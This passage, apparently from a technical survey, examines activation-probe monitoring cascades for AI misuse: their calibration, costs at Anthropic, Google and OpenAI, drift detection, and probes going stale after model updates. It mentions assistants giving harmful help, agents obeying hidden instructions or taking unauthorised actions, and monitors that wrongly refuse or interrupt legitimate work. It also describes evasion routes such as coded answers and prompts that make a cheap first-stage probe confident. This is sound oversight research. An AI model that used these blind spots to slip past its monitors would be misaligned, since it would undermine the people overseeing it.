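With suitable values of $\tau$, the cascade often matched the full classifier while using, on average, only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. Nearly every prompt must have stopped at the first term, because sending 1% of prompts on to one more term raises that average by 64% of the linear probe's parameter count. Evaluating all five terms on every prompt uses 257 times as many parameters as the linear probe.

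Evaluating all five terms takes 257 times as much computation as the linear probe, but this is still only about 1.4 million multiplications per prompt, while Gemma needs about 27 billion to process a single token. Stopping early therefore saves at most 0.005% of the computation for one token. If the extra terms help, an operator might as well evaluate them every time and reserve early stopping for a cascade with a language model as its final stage, which Oldfield and colleagues suggest adding.

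The extra terms did not always help. On Qwen, they raised the F1 score by 1.85 points on held-out prompts from the training collection but by almost nothing on the test set, so they may have learned peculiarities of the training prompts. At one layer of Llama 3.2 3B, the full classifier scored slightly below the linear probe. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that performance often does not rise steadily as terms are added. With 1,700 test prompts, each score has a sampling error of roughly one point, although testing two classifiers on the same prompts removes some of that error from the comparison.

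Choosing a better layer can achieve much of the same improvement as adding extra terms to the probe. The main cascade experiment used layer 40 of Gemma, where the extra terms raised the F1 score from 86.86% to 88.50%. At layer 32, the linear probe alone reached 88.03%, achieving about 70% of that gain without extra computation.

More encouragingly, the full classifier was nearly ten percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts involving stereotypes and discrimination. On ToxicChat, a dataset the classifier had not trained on, the extra terms reduced the false alarm rate from 12.5% to 8.0% and raised the power from 79% to 82%. On another new dataset, the false alarm rate was still 32%, partly because the dataset's creators defined harm differently.

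### Why a confidence band is not an error bound

If a monitor stops only when its estimated probability of harm is below 10% or above 90%, and its probabilities are accurate, fewer than 10% of the prompts it clears will be harmful. This does not limit the missed detection rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that it clears. Suppose that 1% of prompts are harmful and a probe gives every prompt a 1% probability of being harmful. These probabilities are accurate on average, but the monitor always stops at the first term and clears every harmful prompt.

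The probabilities also depend on how common harm was in the training data. If half the training prompts were harmful, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that a prompt is harmful. In traffic where one request in a thousand is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, so fewer than 1% of the alarms at that score would be correct. Retraining on a realistic mixture would correct this, but only while the rate of misuse stayed the same.

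*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) shows that a confidence threshold can transfer badly to new data. In its experiment, a 28-layer model could stop at an earlier layer once its most likely answer had a high enough probability. On data similar to that used to set the threshold, the model ran 22.8 layers on average and changed 0.7% of its decisions. On public datasets it was less confident and almost never reached the threshold, so it ran 27.0 layers and saved little computation. A shift that made the model more confident would be worse for a safety monitor. The cascade would use less computation but miss more attacks, and the requests that could reveal the problem would never reach the more computationally intensive check.

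### Mistakes that the expensive check never sees

Suppose that a probe screens 1,000 attacks, flags 700, clears 50 and passes 250 to a language model. If the language model misses 50 of the 250, the cascade misses 100 attacks, or 10%. Even with a perfect language model, the cascade would still miss the 50 that the probe cleared. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this by finding prompts that make the weaker detector confident they are harmless. The human testers in their study had attacked other models without access to the new detectors, so the results don't show how hard such prompts would be to find.

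*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the high-stakes datasets. Someone asked how to damage another person's car, and the assistant explained how to puncture a tyre. The probe confidently rated the conversation low-stakes. A language model would have corrected the rating, but the conversation ranked 100th out of 128 for uncertainty, so the cascade did not send it to one. In another case, the probe correctly rated a wrist scan report as low-stakes, but the cascade sent it to the language model, which got it wrong.

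Pona and colleagues therefore trained a second probe to predict how much the language model would improve on the first probe's answer. A cascade that could pass up to 35% of cases to the language model was 2.8 percentage points more accurate with this probe than with the uncertainty ranking. When the language model was strong, the second probe's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the true improvement.

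Treating a wider band of scores as unclear catches more of the fast check's mistakes but costs more. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a live test in which a fast judge, JEV, decided which of two answers was correct and sent unclear cases to GPT-6. JEV alone was right 76.1% of the time, and GPT-6 alone 90.2%. With a strict threshold, the combined system caught 93% of JEV's errors and matched GPT-6's accuracy at 75.5% of the cost. A looser threshold reduced the cost to 62% of GPT-6's and lost 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, and a still looser one reduced it to 44% and lost 3.0 points.

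### Calibrating the cascade as a single classifier

An operator can bound the error of the whole cascade by measuring its final decisions on labelled examples, as in the risk control used for running monitors. Calibrating each stage separately instead bounds the error at each stage. *SAFE-KD* (2026) does this for an image classifier, setting a threshold for each exit so that the error among the images that leave there stays below a target. In a misuse monitor, the attacks missed at each stage add up, so three checks that each clear 2% of attacks could together miss 6%.

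*Doomed from the Start* (2026) instead sets one target for the whole cascade, which uses activation probes to abandon agents' failing attempts early. The target is for recall, the share of relevant cases that a classifier identifies correctly. A search determines how much of the permitted loss of recall each check may use. Average recall stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings, and the best cascade saved about 60% of the computation. Dividing the permitted loss equally among the checks saved almost no computation.

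Pona and colleagues give a formal guarantee on the error rate of a cascade, in which a probe is followed by a language model. They first use separate data to list candidate thresholds, starting with those that seem most accurate. They then run both stages on a calibration set and count the cascade's errors at each threshold. They use a binomial test to check whether the true error rate is convincingly below the target, and stop at the first candidate that fails. From the candidates that passed, they choose the one that requires the fewest calls to the language model.

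The procedure needs no correction for multiple comparisons. It can certify a bad threshold only if it certifies the first bad one on the list, and the chance of that is at most the permitted error probability $\delta$.

The procedure was tested on 500 random splits of the data, with a target accuracy of 80% and $\delta$ = 10%. The comparison method accepted any threshold with an observed accuracy of at least 80%.

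| Result | Statistical test | Observed accuracy only |
|---|---|---|
| Splits in which the chosen cascade missed the target | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Splits in which the method found a threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Average share of cases passed on | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |

The comparison method tends to choose a threshold that only just meets the target on the calibration data, and such a threshold often misses the target on new data. The statistical test requires a margin. With about 555 calibration examples, a threshold passes only if the cascade makes at most 98 errors, an error rate of 17.7% instead of 20%. The guarantee therefore more than doubled the number of calls to the language model, and no threshold passed in a third of the splits.

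A misuse monitor needs separate bounds for false alarms and missed detections because, when attacks are rare, it can miss most of them and still have high overall accuracy. An operator who splits the permitted 5% chance of error equally between the two bounds needs at least 368 safe requests and 72 attacks to show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1% and the missed detection rate is below 5%. The cascade must classify all of these requests and attacks correctly. If its true false alarm rate is 0.5%, a more realistic test with the same split would use about 2,100 safe requests and allow 12 false alarms. The cascade would pass this part of the test about 74% of the time.

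The calibration examples need correct labels and must resemble future traffic. Database researchers often calibrate cascades against the expensive model's answers instead. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) provides guarantees relative to those answers that hold even if the cheap model's scores are badly calibrated, although the cascade is then less useful. These guarantees cover only agreement with the expensive model, so an attack that both models miss counts as a correct result.

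The calibration can also stop early. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026) describes a method that certifies a threshold once a running measure of evidence reaches $1/\delta$, as in a betting test. An operator who pays specialists for labels could use this rule to stop buying them as soon as a threshold is certified.

Calibrating on too few examples can also greatly reduce a monitor's power. Gao calibrated a probe on high-stakes data from McKenzie and colleagues with only 69 safe examples. To meet a false alarm target of 5%, Gao had to set the threshold at the highest score among those examples. The probe then flagged just 1% of new safe cases, but it caught only half of the high-stakes ones.

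## What monitoring costs in deployed systems

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use activation probes to monitor publicly available models, and each has disclosed part of what its monitoring costs. The disclosures are hard to compare because Anthropic measures computation against its own earlier system, Google measures it against a language-model classifier, and OpenAI describes a monitor as expensive without giving a number.

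### Anthropic's classifiers before and after probes

In January 2025, Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers, which defend a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safety training. One language model checked each prompt, and another checked the answer as the model generated it. Together they added 23.7% to the computation needed to serve the model, and they refused 0.38% of production queries.

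In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could defeat this design by making the model answer in code, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". A classifier that saw only the answer could not decode it. The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It resisted attacks better but took 50% more computation. To reduce the computation, they put a smaller language model in front of the main classifier and later replaced the smaller model with a linear probe.

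The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| System | Computation (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
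| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the older classifiers' computation, not of the computation used to serve the model. If the older classifiers still added 23.7% to serving computation, the new system would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the researchers used their own implementation of the older design and the systems guarded different models.

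The last step in the table depends on how much computation the first stage uses and how much traffic it passes on to the main classifier. We count one call to the main classifier as 1 unit of computation. The smaller language model uses about a third of a unit and passed on about 10% of traffic, so that cascade averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange. The probe uses almost no computation and passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to 0.055 units, about an eighth as much. Early stopping accounts for only part of the drop from 150 to 3.5. A newer model and more efficient software had already cut the main classifier's computation by a factor of three, and the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 14.

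In the final system, the probe scores every token using activations from all layers and keeps a running average of the scores. When the average crosses a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 55% and 45%. Anthropic measured the refusal rate in a month-long shadow deployment that began on 1 December 2025, in which the system processed real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting the answers. The combined score cleared about 99% of the exchanges that the probe had sent to the classifier.

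Comparing the refusal rate with the original 0.38% overstates the improvement. The researchers' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of queries, and the cascade without a probe refused 0.036%. Adding the probe may therefore have raised refusals by about 40%, unless the traffic changed between measurements. Cunningham and colleagues also found that a probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

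The ranking by vulnerabilities is also uncertain. The newest system faced fewer attempts than the oldest, so even if the two were equally robust and the attempts were independent, there would be a 15% chance of finding at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities in the newest.

### How Google's probes handle a million tokens

A prompt to Gemini can contain a million tokens, and a monitor has to reduce their scores to a single number. An attention probe can do this by averaging the scores with learned weights, so that suspicious tokens count for more. This works on short text. Suppose an attack takes up 50 tokens, each with 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. The attack has 98% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only about 5% in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, where the harmless text determines the score.

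The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes the weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result:

$$\text{score}=\max_t\;\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. Text elsewhere in the prompt can no longer dilute the attack. The table shows the error rates on long prompts and on conversations with several turns.

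| Monitor | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, multi-turn | Missed attacks, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe over the whole text | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.3% | 35.9% |
| Selected probe, ten-token averages | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 26.3% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% |

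Training on long prompts solved the same problem as the ten-token averages, but made training 22 times as expensive. The activations did not fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving them in and out.

Both methods missed some multi-turn attacks, which begin with innocent questions and gradually become explicit. The selected probe missed about a quarter of them, nearly twice as many as Flash. This may be partly because a ten-token average cannot add up weak evidence from several turns, though the activations of later tokens also carry some information about earlier ones. The false alarm rates for multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so the test probably used only 61 harmless conversations. With so few, the rates are imprecise, and the true rate for the selected probe could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%.

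The cascade of the selected probe and Flash could beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. At its lowest error, the cascade passed 8% of cases to Flash, which would normally mean about a twelfth of the cost. The two figures probably describe different thresholds, or the cascade may have passed on shorter prompts, which take less computation to process. Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending, even though the comparison left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

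Google used these findings when it deployed probes against cyber misuse, but the costs and error rates above come from test sets. The probes in the study read only the user's input, so stopping early means skipping the call to Flash rather than cutting off an answer.

### OpenAI's monitors for misuse and misalignment

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes small classifiers that read the activations of two of the three GPT-5.6 models as they write, in higher-risk uses. If the classifiers detect signs of harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. A false alarm from the classifiers therefore delays the answer briefly instead of blocking it, so OpenAI can set a lower threshold for pausing an answer than for refusing one.

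Every conversation also goes through a two-stage cascade. Fast classifiers, some of which use activations, flag conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. For flagged conversations, a language model trained to apply OpenAI's policy determines whether to block the response. On deliberately difficult cases, the full system caught 94.8% of those involving biology and 80.6% of those involving cybersecurity.

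For cybersecurity, OpenAI also reported that the system caught 74.9% of prompts and 79.8% of answers. Checking both seems to help only a little. The system missed 19.4% of cases overall, but it would have missed only about 5% if the two checks' misses were independent. If all three figures describe the same cases, the two checks mostly fail on the same conversations. These figures measure only power, and the burden of running a monitor also depends on how many harmless conversations it flags.

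OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a kind of monitoring that takes more compute. When the model uses tools, OpenAI checks whether it does anything the user did not authorise, such as deleting data. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that this monitoring covers all tool-using inference "with significant compute cost", but gives no figure. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor examines the model's written reasoning, its actions and the whole conversation. Reading that much text takes new forward passes, which probably explains why the monitoring uses so much compute.

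The monitor runs alongside the agent, so the agent doesn't have to wait for approval at each step, but it can take a harmful action before the monitor intervenes. In some products, users can review a paused task and resume it. Conversations run through OpenAI's API cannot resume once the monitor stops them, so a false alarm there can waste all the work done so far.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned users to expect some interruptions of legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. Repeated checking would produce such interruptions in long tasks, but these tasks may also contain more actions that look suspicious.

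OpenAI uses a longer cascade to monitor its own staff's use of models. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

### Where the money goes

The probe's own arithmetic is negligible, even for a linear probe that reads every layer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, assuming 46 layers of 4,096 activations. The model actually has 62 layers of 5,376, which raises the figure to about 667,000 operations, still about a thousandth of one percent of the model's own computation.

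Extracting activations adds little overhead while the model is running. A running average needs only one stored number per conversation, and even an attention probe can update its score token by token. Monitoring becomes expensive when a company stores the activations to train a probe or to test a new one on old traffic. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, so this expense recurs.

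Second-stage models account for nearly all the computation in a cascade that starts with a probe. Anthropic's earlier cascade started with a small language model, which needs more computation than a probe. This model screened all traffic and used about 77% of the cascade's computation, although it was a third the size of the main classifier.

The amount of human review depends on the number of alerts, not the amount of traffic. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories, which are records of an agent's actions, over five months. About 1,000 conversations, or seven a day, triggered moderate-severity alerts for the safety and security teams to review, and many of those came from deliberate tests. At the same alert rate, a monitor of public traffic would create more work in proportion to its traffic. OpenAI sends only some of the accounts flagged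 by its misuse monitors to human reviewers.

Testing before deployment also takes human labor and computing time. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's final system, and OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on a standard graphics processor to search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Early stopping in the deployed monitor does not reduce this work.

Finally, monitoring can deny service to legitimate users, though this isn't a direct expense for any company. OpenAI reports that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and that they also inconvenience legitimate users. The company lets people using ChatGPT and its coding product retry a blocked request on a less capable model, which makes false alarms less disruptive but no less frequent.

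### A budget for one million conversations a day

Suppose a provider handles a million conversations a day, each about 2,000 tokens long, and answering one costs 1 cent. The daily cost of serving the model is then $10,000. The other prices are also assumptions:

- Running a probe costs 0.1% as much as answering, or $10 a day. This is far more than the arithmetic requires and leaves room for other overheads.
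- A classifier call costs a quarter as much as answering, or 0.25 cents.
- A human label costs $5, the price of five minutes from a reviewer paid $60 an hour.

Suppose a system monitors a million conversations a day. As in Anthropic's deployment, the probe sends 5.5% of them to a classifier, and the whole system flags 0.05%. That makes 55,000 classifier calls and 500 alarms a day. Suppose also that 100 of the alarms are correct and 400 are false.

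| What stops early | Cost without stopping early | Cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| The probe, halfway through each conversation | $10 a day | $5 a day |
| Flagged answers, halfway through | $5 a day | $2.50 a day |
| The check itself, when the probe is confident | $2,500 a day | $138 a day |
| An audit of alarms, with a clear result | $3,690 per audit | $1,300 per audit |
| An audit of cleared conversations that finds no harm | $149,780 per audit | $149,780 per audit |

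Stopping the probe halfway saves only $5. Cutting off flagged answers saves even less because there are only 500 of them, so the reason to cut them off is to prevent harm.

Skipping unnecessary classifier calls saves about $2,360 a day, or nearly a quarter of the cost of serving the model. Running the classifier on the 55,000 conversations that the probe flags costs $138 and clears about 54,500 of them. Without these calls, the provider would have to refuse all 55,000 conversations, or raise the probe's threshold and miss more attacks.

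Screening with a small language model, as in Anthropic's earlier cascade, would cost about $1,080 a day in computation, compared with $138 for the probe. At the refusal rates Anthropic measured, the provider would also refuse about 140 fewer conversations a day. If the probe's extra refusals are all false alarms, the probe is still cheaper overall unless each one costs the provider more than about $7.

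Reading every alarm costs $2,500 a day, 18 times as much as the classifier calls. A sequential test can reduce this cost when the provider wants to evaluate the monitor as a whole, but not when it needs a separate verdict on each conversation. Suppose the provider will retrain the probe if more than 90% of its alarms are false, and 80% actually are. As with a limit of 10% and a true share of 20%, the tuned normal mixture of Howard and colleagues needs about 260 labels, compared with 738 for the fixed Hoeffding interval, which saves about $2,390.

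The saving disappears if the true share is 88%. The same mixture would then need about 6,400 labels, more than the 3,500 alarms in a week. An interval that adapts to the variance might need about 2,700 labels, which would cost $13,500. An operator should therefore set a maximum budget before the audit begins and accept that the audit may end without an answer.

Auditing the conversations that the monitor cleared is much more expensive, because harmful ones are rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to label 29,956 random conversations without finding a harmful one. No valid test on a uniform random sample can show this with fewer labels. But if one in 1,000 were harmful, reviewers would find the first after about 1,000 labels on average. A provider whose plan allows no failures could then stop, having spent about $5,000.

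A language model could read the same sample for about $75, with people checking only the conversations it flags. The certificate would then depend on how many of the harmful conversations the language model recognises. A classifier like the one in the cascade would be a poor choice because it would tend to miss the same attacks that the cascade missed. OpenAI's LASER tool uses simple classifiers to select the most informative data for a reasoning model to evaluate, but a sample chosen this way needs weighting before it can be used to estimate a rate.

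Storing activations can cost more than running the probe. One day's traffic contains 2 billion tokens, and saving 4,096 four-byte activations per token takes about 33 terabytes for a single layer. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, keeping the last 30 days of activations would cost about $650 a day, 65 times as much as running the probe. Saving only the probe's score for each token would take 8 gigabytes a day. The scores are enough to recalibrate a threshold, but a new probe would need the activations.

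Monitoring agents can cost more than monitoring conversations. Suppose the provider also runs 50,000 agent tasks a day at $1 each, and having a language model read each one adds 10% to the cost. That adds $5,000 a day, twice the cost of running the classifier on a million ordinary conversations. If a probe could safely clear all but 5.5% of the tasks, the added cost of the language model would fall to $275 a day. But the published escalation rates come from monitors for dangerous requests, and an agent's unauthorised action may be harder to recognise from activations.

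### If a probe costs $10 a day, why stop early?

A probe is cheap enough to run on every token of every conversation. In the example, checking only a random tenth of the traffic would save $9 a day and leave 900,000 conversations unmonitored. A sceptic could therefore argue that cost was a problem only for earlier generations of monitors. That is correct for the probe itself, and Anthropic's decision to monitor every exchange is consistent with it.

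However, someone also has to check whether the probe's alarms are right, and in the example two human labels cost as much as a full day of probing. A provider that runs a cheap probe on everything, rather than on a sample, will get more alarms and so need more labels and second opinions.

The cost of intervening on activations falls between these extremes. The longest certificate that He and colleagues obtained for a small model took about 90,000 forward passes. Even at a tenth of a cent per pass, that would cost about $90, or perhaps twice that with the search for a circuit. Early stopping therefore saves much less on interventions that a program can score than on human labels. It would save more if experts had to judge each result.

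Reducing false alarms can save more money than any of these stopping rules. If the monitor flagged 0.04% of conversations instead of 0.05% and still caught the same attacks, reviewers would read 100 fewer alarms each day. That would save $500, more than three times the cost of all the classifier calls.

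## Whether error rates hold over long periods of live traffic

Even when a monitor has a low false alarm rate, almost all the alarms reviewers see can be false. Suppose a provider handles one million conversations a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% raises about 10,000 false alarms a day. Even if it catches nine of the ten harmful conversations, fewer than one alarm in a thousand is correct.

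The 1% bound holds throughout this example, but a reviewer cares about the share of alarms that are correct. If $\pi$ is the share of conversations that are harmful, $f$ the false alarm rate and $p$ the power, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are correct}=\frac{\pi p}{\pi p+(1-\pi)f}$$

The table applies this formula with a power of 90%. The last column gives the smallest calibration set that can support each rate with 95% confidence.

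| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are correct | Safe conversations needed for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% | 299 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 1.8% | 5,990 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 47% | 299,572 |

At $5 a label, reading 10,000 alarms a day would cost $50,000, five times the assumed cost of answering all the conversations. Anthropic's newest system flags about 0.05% of traffic, and at that rate reviewers would read about 57 alarms for each correct one. For about half the alarms to be correct, the provider would need some 300,000 safe calibration conversations that still resemble current traffic.

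### Detecting a change in a stream

Some misuse is easier to see in a stream of conversations than in any single one. In the earlier example, a probe flags 1% of ordinary conversations and 5% of those in a misuse campaign. A sceptic bets against the hypothesis that the traffic is ordinary, and an alarm is triggered if the sceptic's capital reaches 100. If all the traffic is ordinary, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1%. But the sceptic loses money on ordinary traffic, and after 10,000 ordinary conversations the logarithm of the capital has fallen by about 247. A campaign that starts then would need about 6,100 conversations to trigger an alarm, compared with 112 if it had started at the beginning.

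The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this by topping the capital up to 1 before each bet:

$$M_n = L_n\,\max(M_{n-1},\,1)$$

Here $L_n$ is the return on one record, which is 5 for a flag and about 0.96 otherwise. In a related method, the Shiryaev–Roberts test, a new sceptic joins with a capital of 1 at every record, and the monitor adds up everyone's money:

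$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1}+1)$$

Both tests need only one stored number per stream. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extended them to problems where the exact distribution of the data is unknown. An e-detector is a running measure of evidence whose expected value on ordinary traffic, at any stopping time, is at most the expected number of records seen by then. The Shiryaev–Roberts total is an e-detector because the sceptics have put in one unit per record and their bets are fair.

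The guarantee follows in one line. If the monitor raises an alarm at record $N$, when the total reaches $1/\alpha$, then

$$\frac1\alpha\;\le\;\mathbb E[M_N]\;\le\;\mathbb E[N]$$

so on ordinary traffic the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\alpha$ records. With a threshold of one million, the provider in the example would see about one false alarm a day at most.

As with e-values, the records need not be independent if each bet is fair given the past. An operator who doesn't know how intense a campaign will be can average several e-detectors. Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball scores, assuming only that no game was decided by more than 80 points. With a threshold of 1,000 games, the detector signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

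### Why a fixed threshold must eventually fire

An average time between false alarms is a weaker guarantee than a limit on the chance of ever raising one. Huang and Veeravalli (2025) point out in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* that with a fixed threshold, the chance of a false alarm approaches 100% as the stream gets longer. Topping up the capital keeps the test sensitive, but also keeps giving safe traffic new chances to cross the threshold. If false alarms come at random, once per million records on average, a week of seven million records has a 99.9% chance of at least one.

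Huang and Veeravalli restore the stronger guarantee, a limit $\delta$ on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, by raising the threshold over time. In one version, the threshold on the capital at record $n$ is $\pi^2n^2/(6\delta)$. This is the reciprocal of the schedule that Asiaee uses to allocate the error probability of a confidence sequence. The table shows roughly how many records each rule needs to detect the campaign, ignoring the overshoot on the last flag.

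| Rule | Guarantee on ordinary traffic | Campaign starts after a day (1 million records) | Campaign starts after a year (365 million records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sceptic betting since the start, alarm at 100 | at most a 1% chance of any false alarm | 600,000 | 219 million |
| CUSUM, rising threshold | at most a 1% chance of any false alarm | 793 | 1,079 |
| CUSUM, threshold of 1 million | average of at least 1 million records to a false alarm | 335 | 335 |
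| CUSUM, threshold of 365 million | average of at least 365 million records to a false alarm | 478 | 478 |

The growing delay in the second row is unavoidable. Huang and Veeravalli prove that if a detector limits the chance of any false alarm over a long period, its delay must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of that period. A provider with staff to investigate alarms will usually do better with a fixed threshold, since reducing false alarms from one a day to one a year adds only 143 records to the delay.

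These delays apply if the campaign raises the flag rate of the monitored stream from 1% to 5%. Ten harmful conversations among a million would raise it only from 1% to 1.001%, and a detector that allows one false alarm a day would take more than seven years to detect that change. A provider should therefore run separate detectors on smaller streams, such as groups of related accounts. This does not increase the total number of false alarms, because each detector averages at least a million of its own records between false alarms.

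These detectors need the correct ordinary flag rate for each group, meaning how often the probe flags that group's harmless conversations. If a probe flags 3% of security researchers' harmless conversations, a detector that assumes 1% will raise a false alarm every one or two thousand records. The detectors need labels only for the safe examples used to estimate the ordinary rate, so they can raise an alarm immediately. Reviewers then have to find out whether misuse caused the extra flags.

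### An audit of probes as alarms

Gao ran the most thorough test of whether activation probes work as alarms, an audit of four prediction tasks. The main purpose was to find out which claims about a probe still hold when an operator has to fix a threshold in advance and accept the result.

One of the four tasks was to recognise high-stakes conversations. The other three were to predict whether Llama 3.2 3B would refuse a request, whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent would obey instructions hidden in its data, and whether a web-browsing agent would fail its task. For the two agent tasks, Gao fixed the probes, thresholds and rules before generating any test results. For the conversation and refusal tasks, Gao had seen earlier results on the benchmarks used.

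In the hidden-instructions task, Gao used 345 cases to train the probe, 119 to set the threshold and 119 to test it. The agent attempted every test case ten times, and 1,165 of the 1,190 attempts finished. The probe had a valid moment to make its prediction in 602 attempts, across 82 cases. The agent behaved safely at least once in 75 of those cases, obeyed the attacker at least once in 38, and did both in 31.

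The table shows results for the main probes. Ranking accuracy is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Task | Negative cases for calibration | Ranking accuracy | False alarms and power, 5% target | False alarms and power, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 94% | 1.0%, 50% | 2.0%, 65% |
| Refusals | 372 | 93% | 1.8%, 72% | 8.7%, 78% |
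| Hidden instructions | 100 | 80% | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| Web-browsing failures | 23 | 87% | no valid threshold | no valid threshold |

The weakest of Gao's three claims, that the activations contain information about the outcome, held in all four tasks. A stronger claim, that a probe improves on a monitor that reads only the text available at the same moment, held for high-stakes conversations and refusals. With a 5% target, adding the probe to the text monitor raised the power from 38% to 64% on high-stakes conversations and from 61% to 72% on refusals. On hidden instructions with a 10% target, the text monitor caught the same 22 of the 38 cases with or without the probe.

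The strongest claim is that the alarm works in operation, with a false alarm rate within the target and enough power to be useful. This claim did not hold in any task. Gao chose to require 80% power at both false alarm targets, and the refusal probe came within about two percentage points of that at the 10% target. An operator who required less power might accept the refusal probe, but the hidden-instructions probe would fail any reasonable standard.

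Results also depended on what counted as one case. Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false alarm just as extra monitors do. At 5% per attempt, the chance reaches 64% over twenty independent attempts. Calibrating on each case's highest score controls this, but it raises the threshold and reduces detection power. With a 5% false-alarm target, the combined text-and-probe monitor caught 14% of the successful hidden-instructions cases when each case was one attempt, and 3% when each case was ten. An operator whose agents retry failed tasks therefore can't use a threshold calibrated on single attempts.

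An overall error rate can also hide a poor result for one group. At the 5% target, the text monitor raised false alarms on 2.7% of hidden-instructions cases overall but on 14% of those involving the messaging program Slack. The 14% is imprecise because it comes from only two false alarms, but the calibration does not guarantee the target rate for individual groups.

The benchmarks automatically labeled every attempt. On live traffic, someone would have to determine whether an agent had followed hidden instructions, which may take days or never happen. Setting a threshold for false alarms requires only safe cases, which are easy to collect because nearly all traffic is safe, but measuring power requires confirmed attacks.

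Gao's audit used only benchmarks, so even the claims that passed have not been tested on months of changing traffic. All these calibration guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases and that nobody chose the new cases to mislead the monitor.

### Probes that go stale after a model update

Updating the model can break that resemblance, because it changes the activations that a probe reads. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and measured the probes' ranking accuracy after twelve kinds of update. Duan counted a fall of at least five percentage points as a big drop.

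Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, caused a big drop in probe performance in only 1.9% of 840 tests. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, caused one in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. The frequency of big drops also varied with what the probe detected, from 57% of tests for private information to 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusals.

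Probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy, so the information had usually moved rather than disappeared. Duan also found a way to repair old probes without labels, by running the same prompts through the old and new models, estimating how the activations had shifted, and converting the new activations back before applying the old probe. This worked on all 111 stale probes tested, where success meant recovering at least half the lost ranking accuracy or raising ranking accuracy above 70%.

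An update that adds the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged but can still push more safe prompts across the threshold. If the scores are normally distributed, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 15%.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, observed almost exactly this. They set thresholds for a 1% false alarm rate and kept them fixed through 16 public model updates, two of which they also tested on a second dataset, for 18 tests in total. In the worst test, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while ranking accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points. For a provider with a million conversations a day, that would raise daily false alarms from about 10,000 to 151,000. In another test, power fell from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in ranking accuracy.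 None of the 18 probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

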